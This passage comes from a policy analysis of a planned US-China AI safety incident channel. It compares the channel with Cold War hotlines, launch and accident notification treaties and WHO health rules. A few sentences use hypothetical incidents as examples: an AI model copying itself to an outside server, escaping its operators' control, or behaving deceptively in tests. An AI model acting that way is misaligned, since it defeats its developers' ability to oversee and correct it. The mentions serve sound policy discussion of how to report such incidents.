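The governments have not published a threshold for notifying each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's word "serious" clearly covers only extreme cases, such as a model that shuts down a foreign hospital's computers. It is harder to say whether a government should report a model that copied itself to an outside server and ran there for an hour before its developer deleted it, since no one was hurt but other laboratories would want to know.

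The texts also don't name an office in either country to operate the channel, and there is no obvious candidate. Asia Society counts at least nine American offices with some relevant knowledge or authority, including the Treasury, the State Department, the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. None of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or negotiating with other countries about their risks. China similarly divides responsibility among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military.

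Although Bessent negotiated the channel, Treasury staff will not necessarily answer it. The office that receives a warning must understand the technical message and know whom to alert, even at night. If the two governments choose different kinds of office, a Chinese engineer might reach an American diplomat, just as the two delegations in Geneva were poorly matched.

There is no deadline for sending a warning or answering one. Bessent spoke of prompt warnings, which could mean within minutes or within a few days. How fast they need to be depends on the incident. A reply the next day may be useless if an intrusion is still spreading, but officials could take a week to discuss a new kind of deceptive behaviour that a laboratory found in a test.

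The texts also leave out private companies, which will usually know about an incident before any government does. Neither requires companies to report incidents to their governments or gives them a place in the exchange. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order began to create a classified process for evaluating models, but according to Asia Society the process is voluntary and concentrates on cyber risks. The US government could therefore promise in good faith to share warnings but learn of an accident too late to do so.

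EconoTimes noted that the public statements do not explain what happens after an alert. The receiving government might keep the information secret, pass it to its own companies so they can protect themselves, or use it to justify sanctions. A government that doesn't know which to expect has a reason to stay silent. The agreement can only be judged as a plan until officials settle these points, perhaps in a confidential document.

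### Chip export controls and the channel

Stanciuc reported that the Manhattan talks did not cover chip export controls. The most likely reason is that the controls had been a central dispute in Geneva, where no second session followed. The United States also had little wish to trade one of its main means of slowing Chinese AI development for an incident channel that benefits both countries. For China, a channel without concessions on chips was still better than no warning.

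The governments had also said little about chips in Beijing. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were "not a major topic of discussion", and Trump first said the issue "didn't come up", according to Fudan University. Yet the two countries do bargain over chips. By the time of the Beijing summit, the United States had relaxed controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, according to one contribution to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

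In November, the United States tested whether AI safety could be kept separate from chip export controls. BigGo Finance reported that it tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rule took effect on the day the presidents met.

The presidents still met and discussed AI, so the rule did not immediately end the talks. But Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained major disputes. China could respond to further restrictions by suspending the dialogue, as it suspended several military talks with the United States in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

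The rule could also make China's warnings less candid. Suppose a Chinese company's model escapes its operators' control in a data centre that uses restricted American chips. A useful warning would include the model's location and the hardware it was running on. It might also reveal how the company obtained its computing power, which American officials could use to cut off the supply. Chinese officials would have to weigh the danger of the incident against the loss of the chips. A promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls would reduce this conflict, but American officials might not want to ignore evidence that a company had broken the law.

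### Military crisis communications

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the two countries' militaries would conclude a separate memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Both governments said that they would speed up this work, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum would add to existing arrangements, which include a direct telephone link between the militaries since 2008.

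The Chinese text does not connect the memorandum to AI or the incident channel to the armed forces. This division makes sense for many events, because commanders are the right people to discuss a near collision between warships, and civilian specialists are better placed to explain why a company's chatbot failed a safety test.

Some of the most dangerous incidents would concern both civilian and military officials. If a commercial AI system in one country broke into the other's electricity network, a civilian office might receive the explanation while military officers were preparing a response. After an accident with an autonomous military drone, the officers who received the call might need civilian engineers to judge whether a software fault was plausible. The two governments would need to decide in advance which line to use and how staff on each line would pass messages to the other.

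## Did nuclear and military hotlines work in crises?

Hotlines have sometimes helped rival governments explain a military movement or negotiate a ceasefire. Leaders have also used them to threaten each other, and some calls went unanswered. The link between Washington and Moscow has the longest and best-documented record. The lines between Washington and Beijing have worked much less well, because Chinese officials have repeatedly declined to talk during crises.

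### From the Cuban missile crisis to the 1963 agreement

After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to negotiate through ordinary diplomatic channels. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes messages that took many hours to arrive. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from Khrushchev offering a settlement. Before they answered it, a second letter arrived with tougher terms, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which one reflected Soviet intentions.

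Both governments had proposed faster communications before the crisis, but only within much larger disarmament plans. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union would not separate its July 1962 proposal from the rest of its programme. In December the United States offered measures that the two countries could adopt one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the communications link in April 1963, negotiators signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August.

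In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called the hotline agreement a "limited but practical step". Like the planned US-China incident channel, it restricted no technology and needed no inspectors. Taylor and Bean (2022) point out in *Close Calls* that it also left both leaders free to stay silent. The two governments first agreed in 1971 on a list of events they had to report.

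### How the Washington-Moscow link worked

The Washington-Moscow hotline has never carried speech, although films usually show it as a red telephone. Its first version connected teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent over a telegraph line. Each leader wrote in his own language, and translators at the receiving end translated the message. Writing was slower than talking, but it gave leaders time to choose their words and let advisers check an alarming phrase against the original.

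Under FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government gave four sets of teleprinters to the other, with a year's supply of spare parts, so that both ends could print Russian and English. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup, which was needed because a bulldozer driver near Copenhagen and a farmer in Finland each cut the cable by accident.

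The operators encrypted messages by combining them with random characters from a tape that they used only once. Each government prepared the tapes for its own messages and delivered these tapes through the embassies. This method is very secure if nobody copies the tape, and neither country had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere.

Staff tested the Washington-Moscow hotline every hour. The Americans sent a test message in the even hours and the Soviets in the odd ones, often using passages from writers such as Shakespeare and Chekhov. The Americans avoided *Winnie the Pooh*, in case the Soviets took a story about a foolish bear as an insult to Russia.

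The governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which began working in 1978. They added fax machines in 1986, so that leaders could send maps, and a computer link in 2008. Operators now use chat to coordinate and email for the leaders' messages. But the link was never built to survive a nuclear war. Miller cites the strategic analyst Desmond Ball, who warned in 1991 that it would probably fail during a large nuclear exchange, when leaders might need it to arrange a ceasefire.

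### The 1967 war

On 5 June 1967 war broke out between US-backed Israel and its Soviet-backed Arab neighbours. That morning Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent President Lyndon Johnson the first substantive message since the hotline opened, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The two leaders exchanged 20 messages in six days.

The exchange began awkwardly. According to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, the American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House only after he learned this. The American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin", so Johnson's first message began that way. The Soviets wondered whether he was making fun of them. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, who advised Johnson during the war, told this story in a 1968 interview recorded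 by Davis in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

The link's best-known success came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, by mistake. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet or Egyptian officers could have concluded that the United States was joining the war. At 11:17 a.m. Johnson messaged Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The message reached Moscow seven minutes later, and within an hour Kosygin replied that he had passed it to Egypt's president. Thompson considered this "a very successful use of the hot line" and thought it had impressed the Soviets.

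Declassified records in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* collection show that a State Department official had already given the Soviet embassy the same explanation by ordinary telephone at 10:15 a.m., an hour before the hotline message. Johnson's message did not mention that the fleet commander had authorised the pilots to destroy any forces attacking the ship. It was also out of date when Johnson sent it, because the commander had recalled the aircraft at about 10:40 a.m. It still gave Kosygin the assurance he most needed, that the United States was not entering the war.

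A fast link could not make up for slow communication within a government. On 6 June Johnson asked Kosygin to support a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In the meantime the Soviet ambassador to the UN accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which was worse for the Soviet Union's allies. Thompson thought the United States would probably have accepted the earlier wording.

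On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the link to make a threat. If the fighting did not stop within hours, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, which might lead to a clash with the United States. Johnson had a translation 17 minutes after the message left Moscow. Thompson checked that the Russian text contained the word "military".

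Johnson's written reply was calm. He told Kosygin that Israel had promised to stop and that, according to the American ambassador there, the Israelis believed the firing had ended. But he also approved McNamara's proposal to turn the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. CIA director Richard Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the movement to Moscow at once, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*.

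Kosygin answered that Johnson's information was wrong and that Israel was still advancing on Damascus. He had continuous contact with the Syrian capital. The Americans had no way to reach the Syrian government, so Helms tried to get information through friendly embassies. The two leaders could not establish over the hotline which of them was right. Tension eased when televised UN proceedings showed that Israel had accepted ceasefire arrangements, and the fighting died down.

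### The 1973 war

After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the superpowers arranged a ceasefire, but Israeli forces kept advancing and trapped an Egyptian army. On 23 October, Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev used the hotline to accuse Israel of "treachery" and ask for joint action to enforce the ceasefire (Brezhnev, 1973, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). President Richard Nixon replied 34 minutes after the message arrived. He wrote that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, but that he would insist that Israel respect it.

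The most dangerous message arrived at 10 p.m. the next day. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) proposed that both countries send troops to Egypt and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces.

This message probably didn't travel over the hotline. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) lists it separately from the hotline protests, and the Americans delivered their reply to the Soviet embassy at 5:40 the next morning, according to the U.S. State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, already had a well-used private channel, which the two governments seem to have preferred at the worst moment of the crisis.

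A faster message might not have helped, because the Americans were unsure of Soviet motives. In a phone call that night, Kissinger and the White House chief of staff, Alexander Haig, agreed that the Soviets were exploiting Nixon's weakness during the Watergate scandal. Later evidence suggests that the Soviet behaviour was "simply a case of bad crisis management", according to an article summarised in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*.

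The leaders returned to the hotline on 26 and 27 October to settle practical matters. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to ask Israel to let food, medicine and blood through to the trapped Egyptian army, and discussed who should serve as UN observers. He also quoted Brezhnev's threat to explain why the United States had reacted so strongly.

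### How much credit the link deserves

Historians disagree about the link's effect. Taylor and Bean contrast two studies of the 1967 war. Haraldur Egilsson concluded that the link cleared up misunderstandings that could have led to escalation. Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon agreed that some Soviet messages reduced tension, but found that Soviet leaders also used the link to gain time, hide their intentions, assign blame and threaten intervention. They added that the link could be too fast because leaders who answered at once had less time to consult allies or wait for reports from diplomats.

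The surviving messages show what the leaders wrote and how quickly they received it, but not what would have happened without the link. In 1967, for example, the superpowers were also negotiating at the UN and through their embassies, and Israel stopped advancing after it had captured the Golan Heights from Syria. Much of the favourable testimony comes from American officials who took part. Governments don't have to disclose their use of a hotline, so other successes and failures may remain secret.

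Miller gives several examples of governments using the link to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Kissinger and Haig drafted a hotline message to "keep up the pressure" on the Soviet Union. President Jimmy Carter said he used the link to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. A clear warning may prevent a miscalculation, but such messages can also make a crisis worse.

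Neither government used the link in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. In September 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, the Soviet military did not use it to ask whether the launch was real. An officer who believes that an attack has begun may see little point in asking the attacker. Taylor and Bean also mention a dispute over whether American officials should have reported the 1980 explosion of one of their missiles in Arkansas. The accident did not threaten the Soviet Union, but Soviet officials might have misread it.

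### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Their staff work around the clock and exchange the notifications that arms-control agreements require, such as those for missile launches.

A message between leaders is a sign of crisis. The United States argued in 1962 that the link should be kept for emergencies, and in 1967 the Soviets insisted that Johnson be present before the exchange began. If presidents used the hotline to announce every missile test, they would either alarm each other or stop treating its messages as urgent. A duty officer can send notice of a test without suggesting that anything is wrong.

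Routine traffic also teaches the staff what a normal message looks like and how the other side's procedures work, and it helps them find faults in the equipment. However, they can't decide how their country will respond to an attack, so if a notice describes something dangerous, they still have to find someone who can. Miller therefore treats the centres as a way of preventing crises, to be used alongside a line between leaders.

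In 2013 the United States and Russia extended these arrangements to cyber incidents, creating what Miller lists as a separate cyber hotline. Cyber incidents are harder to explain than missile launches. Radar can show where a missile came from, but hackers can route an attack through computers in other countries, and a government may not know whether its own citizens are responsible. A government can therefore easily deny responsibility over the hotline, and the other side will have trouble checking whether the denial is true.

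The best-known hotline message about a cyber matter was a warning to Moscow on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. President Barack Obama's administration used the link to repeat that it would treat interference in the election as a grave matter. Nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the message changed Russia's plans.

Lines between military commanders have had mixed results since then. During the Syrian civil war, American and Russian officers regularly used a line meant to keep their forces apart. They constantly needed it because their aircraft operated in the same area. The two militaries set up a similar line after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but by that November they had used it only once, according to an unnamed American official. They did not use it when a Ukrainian missile landed in Poland, a NATO member.

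### The United States and China

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter jet collided with a US Navy reconnaissance plane. President George W. Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach Chinese President Jiang Zemin, according to an analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. The two countries had agreed on a leaders' hotline three years earlier, so a lack of equipment was probably not the main reason he failed.

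A separate defence telephone link opened in April 2008, after years of resistance from China's Defence Ministry. An American call goes first to a communications office serving China's leadership, which can decide whether to pass it on to the military. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

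The clearest refusal came in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. American officials said it was spying, and China said it was a civilian airship. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, shortly afterwards. Wei declined the call, although the two had met in Cambodia less than three months earlier.

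Defence Ministry spokesman Tan Kefei explained China's refusal by saying that the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Caixin's *Beijing Rejects U.S. Phone Call to Thrash Out Balloon Spat* (2023) adds that the ministry accused the United States of setting "a very bad precedent". China's Foreign Ministry had already called the shooting an overreaction, according to CNN (2023). From this point of view, refusing the call was a protest against the United States for using force first and asking to talk afterwards.

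American analysts suspect that China has a more general reason for avoiding hotlines than the one the Chinese spokesman gave. One analyst quoted by The Christian Science Monitor thought that China did not want to make it easier for the United States to fly patrols over the South China Sea. The patrols would be less risky if both sides could always resolve a collision by telephone. Taylor and Bean report that American diplomats similarly worry that China avoids hotlines to keep its opponents uncertain.

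American officials complain that this approach leaves them with no one to talk to when they most need it. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, calls China's refusal to take American calls during crises a longstanding problem and argues that the two countries need some trust first. But trust may not be a precondition, since American and Soviet leaders used their hotline while deeply distrusting each other.

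China has agreed to hotlines with Russia, South Korea, India, Vietnam, Taiwan and Japan, by Miller's count, so it does not reject them in principle. But an agreement does not guarantee a working line: China and India announced theirs in 2010, and Miller found that disputes over the details still seemed to be holding it up ten years later. The United States and China restored military contacts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

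### When governments answer

The table below shows how long leaders and defence chiefs waited for a reply. The 1967 times come from records in Davis and the Jewish Virtual Library, except the time of Kosygin's first message, which comes from The Liberty Incident. The 1973 figure starts when the message arrived.

| Date | Purpose of the message or call | Time before a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 1967 | Kosygin asked for help to stop the war | 1 hour |
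| 6 June 1967 | Johnson sought support for a UN resolution | More than 8 hours |
| 8 June 1967 | Johnson explained the flight towards the *Liberty* | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 10 June 1967 | Kosygin threatened military action | 51 minutes |
| 23 October 1973 | Brezhnev protested about the ceasefire | 34 minutes |
| April 2001 | Bush wanted to discuss the aircraft collision | No contact after 12 attempts |
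| February 2023 | Austin wanted to discuss the balloon | China refused the call |

Governments seem to answer hotline messages when they think silence could hurt them. A friendly tone did not guarantee a quick answer, and Kosygin's threat on 10 June 1967 got one of the fastest. Johnson had reason to fear that Soviet forces would enter the Six-Day War if he delayed. In February 2023, the United States had already shot down the Chinese balloon when it called. Chinese leaders had little to lose by refusing the call, and they could show their anger by doing so.

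Leaders also have to be able to answer without serious political damage. Nixon could reply to Brezhnev in private and still blame Egypt. If Wei had taken Austin's call days after the shootdown, people in China might have thought he was accepting the shootdown. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand that answering a call is not a concession, and by letting specialists handle the technical facts while leaders continue to protest in public.

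A hotline also needs someone available who has the authority to reply. President Johnson was in the White House with his senior advisers on 10 June 1967 and could approve a reply within half an hour. A Chinese officer who needs permission from the political leadership before picking up the telephone can't approve a reply that quickly, however good the equipment is.

The recipient of a hotline message needs some way to check what the sender says. The Soviets were watching the US fleet in 1967, so they could compare Johnson's explanation of the flight with what the aircraft did. On 10 June Kosygin and Johnson had conflicting reports from Syria, and more messages did not settle the disagreement until evidence arrived from the UN.

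Regular use helps keep a hotline staffed and its equipment working, but the two sides still need a reason to talk. Miller notes that North and South Korea have used their hotline for daily contact but have also interrupted it in periods of tension.

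## What do accident and launch notification agreements require?

Notification agreements require governments to warn each other about certain events, while a hotline only gives them a way to do so. The agreements define which events require a message, how soon it is due and what it must contain. The United States and Russia have apparently followed their rule on missile launches since 1988. Rules on accidents have worked less well, mainly because the government that had the accident usually decides whether it was serious enough to report.

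### Nuclear weapons accidents: the 1971 agreement

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about events that might look like the start of a war. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, even elaborate precautions could not rule out a nuclear disaster caused by a technical fault, human error or an unauthorised act.

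Article 2 covers accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents in which a nuclear weapon might detonate. Article 3 covers alarms, such as a missile warning system detecting unidentified objects or showing signs of interference. In both cases the government must notify the other side immediately, but only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 4 requires advance notice of any planned launch of a missile that will leave the country's territory in the direction of the other party. The agreement sets no minimum notice period and does not specify what the messages must contain.

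These conditions exclude many accidents and launches. A government need not report a weapons accident that carries no risk of war, or the test of a missile that flies in another direction. American officials could reasonably conclude that the 1980 missile explosion in Arkansas, an accident on their own soil, created no risk of war, regardless of how it looked to Soviet officials.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 fits Article 3 better. But once officers had recognised the error, the Soviet government could argue that the risk of war had passed and it had nothing left to report. And a late report would only reveal a fault in its warning system, so the duty to warn is weak after an alarm as well as during one.

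### Incidents at sea: the 1972 agreement

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the early Cold War. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a history by David Winkler, counts some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes one from May 1968, when a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near an American aircraft carrier off Norway. The two navies signed an agreement in 1972.

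Most of the agreement sets rules of behaviour, such as bans on simulating attacks on the other side's ships or shining searchlights at their bridges. The notification rule covers planned actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a navy should normally announce these actions three to five days ahead. It uses the public notices that warn pilots and sailors to avoid an area. These notices don't have to identify the hazard, so a captain may know to avoid the area without knowing that a missile will land there. The agreement does not apply in territorial waters, and it covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

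A separate procedure covers incidents that have already happened. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) directed commanders to report a possible violation promptly and to send a detailed account within 15 working days, with a timeline, a chart of the ships' movements and, if possible, video. American officers could then raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché. The instruction specified that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests". Both navies review the evidence at an annual meeting.

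That meeting went ahead in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a few months earlier. The United States claimed that Soviet forces had broken the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, and then twice more. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how American naval leaders considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Defense Department lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations, and that a delay might let the Soviets claim the United States had breached the agreement. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment.

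Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans complained at these meetings about a pattern of harassment, the Soviets stopped it. The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Winkler's history lists more than 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016, or about seven a year, compared with about nine a year before the agreement. This suggests only a modest fall, although the later figure includes encounters with China and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of event.

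Some violations also go unreported. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) said that American units were reporting too few incidents with Russia, which weakened the US position at the annual talks. This was partly because an encounter could count as safe and professional under the navy's other reporting rules and still break the agreement. The navy told commanders to report any doubtful case and let headquarters judge it. Since a navy can fail to report incidents even when it has good reason to complain about them, a government's silence after an accident may sometimes reflect poor procedures more than a decision to hide it.

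### Missile launches: the 1988 agreement

The 1971 and 1972 agreements still allowed some long-range missile tests without notice. President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1982 that the superpowers announce all of them. The Soviet Union at first refused to separate such measures from a larger arms-control treaty, but agreed to do so in May 1988. The two governments signed the new agreement later that month, and it took effect on signing.

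The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, published by the U.S. Department of State, requires notice of any launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The notice must arrive through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 24 hours before the launch. It must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. It stays valid for four days, and no further notice is required if the launch is postponed within that period or cancelled.

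The negotiators protected some military secrets. For a submarine launch, the notifying country need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean. It also decides how large an impact area to declare and does not have to identify the missile. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles or shorter-range missiles launched from land.

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988, although the governments keep most compliance data confidential. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that both countries were still giving at least 24 hours' notice, according to The Jerusalem Post. Russia had stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Alberque and colleagues took the lack of complaints since the expiry as a sign that notices continue.

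A rule on announcing launches is easier to keep than a rule on reporting accidents. A government plans a missile test well in advance and loses little by announcing it. The other side's satellites will probably see the launch anyway, so a government that stays silent risks both discovery and a dangerous misreading of the test.

A launch notice still has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

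India and Pakistan have a similar agreement, signed in 2005, which requires 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. The agreement did not apply because it covered only planned tests of ballistic missiles. India did not use its hotlines with Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident at a press conference 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate.

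China has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, but it has no such agreement with the United States. On 6 July 2026, China test-fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) quotes an American official who complained that China had given only a few hours' warning and too little detail. China's defence ministry presented the notice as proof of China's openness, according to Xinhua's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). Without an agreed deadline, the two governments could not settle whether the warning was adequate.

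In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. According to Kurs' *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of intercontinental missile launches*, they wanted each notice to give details including the general class of missile and its direction. The Global Times editorial *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (People's Daily, 2026) cited analysts who saw the demand for longer notice as an attempt to probe China's military secrets. The US-Russian terms would reveal less than the editorial warned, because they require neither the missile's class nor the submarine's exact position.

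### Nuclear accidents: the 1986 convention

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning. No general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Chatham House argues that the disaster made binding rules possible after Cold War tensions had blocked them, and that the IAEA helped by providing a place to negotiate. The negotiators could also work from voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in January 1985. Government experts drafted the treaty in about four weeks that summer. They left out reactor safety standards, which could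 have taken years to negotiate. The convention needed only three states' consent to take effect, which it did on 27 October.

The country responsible for the facility or activity where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the states that may be affected. The first message gives the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The country must then promptly send the information it has about the cause, the quantity and composition of the radioactive material, the weather and any protective measures, and keep it up to date. Because these details can follow later, officials don't have to understand an accident fully before they report it.

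The trigger is much less precise. A country must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border, and if it "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention gives no radiation dose that counts as significant. A fixed dose would be clearer but could be hard to apply in the first hours, when engineers may not know how much material has escaped or where the wind will carry it.

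The country where the accident happened therefore makes the first judgment, and it usually controls the best evidence. The IAEA has no power to rule that the trigger has been met. Neighbours can ask for more information, but the convention requires a state to answer only if it has already provided some. A dispute could go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out of both when they join, and a ruling would come far too late to serve as a warning.

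Accidents with nuclear weapons are the main exception. States may report them under the convention but don't have to.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. France's radiation-protection institute concluded that it had probably come from somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear facilities were responsible, and no country reported an accident. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm health. Even if the release had come from a Russian plant, Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply because the release had no safety significance abroad.

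### Disease outbreaks: the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, bind nearly every country. The previous version required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it did not cover SARS, a new disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. The 2005 version replaced the list with a test that can also cover unknown diseases.

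The test is in Annex 2 and has four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, a new type of human influenza or SARS, whatever the answers. The fourth question is unusual because it makes the penalties a government might fear, such as travel bans, a reason to report. An unexpected outbreak that might lead to travel bans must therefore be reported even if few people are ill.

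The government must send the notice within 24 hours of assessing the event. National authorities have 48 hours to assess urgent reports from local officials, so up to three days can pass between receiving such a report and sending the notice. Any delay in local reporting adds to that. After the first notice, the government must keep sending details such as case numbers, laboratory results and the conditions affecting the disease's spread.

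WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for the government to report. It asks the country to verify them, and the country must reply within 24 hours. If the country refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other governments. A government that is unsure whether an outbreak meets the test can also consult WHO in confidence. The reporting state judges only whether to send a notice, and the director-general of WHO, advised by an expert committee, decides whether the event is an international emergency.

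### The first weeks of COVID-19

By 30 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had found a cluster of patients with pneumonia of unknown cause, some of them seriously ill. The city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals that day. The outbreak was unusual and its impact was potentially serious, so it already seems to have met two of the four criteria. China could reply that officials were still assessing it, in which case the regulations' 24-hour notification period had not begun.

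WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a statement on the Wuhan commission's website. It asked China to verify the reports on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for an answer had passed. WHO's power to ask was still valuable because its request set a deadline that did not depend on China's own assessment.

The delays that followed probably did more harm. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 3 January. Other countries needed the sequence to develop tests, but Chinese health officials ordered the laboratories not to publish findings without permission. A team in Shanghai released a sequence on 11 January without official approval, and the government shared sequences the next day. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

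China's government has said it reported openly and regularly from 3 January. Some of the uncertainty was real, since doctors must investigate a new disease to learn how it spreads. But the duty to send updates applied even while facts were uncertain, and the government had laboratory results it could have shared sooner. An independent panel set up at the request of WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the regulations' procedures for notification and declaring an emergency were far too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

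WHO could not penalise China for the delay. Chatham House lists WHO's lack of enforcement powers among the reasons international coordination failed, along with disputes over the virus's origin and governments' readiness to blame each other. Blame also makes the next government facing an outbreak less willing to share early details that might embarrass it.

### The price of an honest report

WHO declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020 and advised against restricting travel or trade. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. Many other countries also imposed restrictions. China had reported the outbreak late, so this case is weak evidence of how governments treat a state that reports honestly.

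On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later called Omicron, to WHO. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting variants. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

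The governments that closed their borders may have acted reasonably. They didn't yet know how severe the variant was, and even a short delay might have given them time to prepare. But each government gained whatever protection its own ban provided, while southern Africa bore much of the cost in lost trade and tourism. A country watching this could conclude that it was better off waiting for another country to find the next variant.

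The regulations try to limit such penalties. A government that adds its own travel measures should have scientific grounds for them and should make them no more restrictive than necessary. If the measures seriously interfere with travel, the government must explain them to WHO within 48 hours. However, WHO can only ask it to reconsider, and the regulations provide no compensation for the country that reported. The regulations enforce fair treatment of countries that report no better than they enforce the duty to report.

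### Comparing the five agreements

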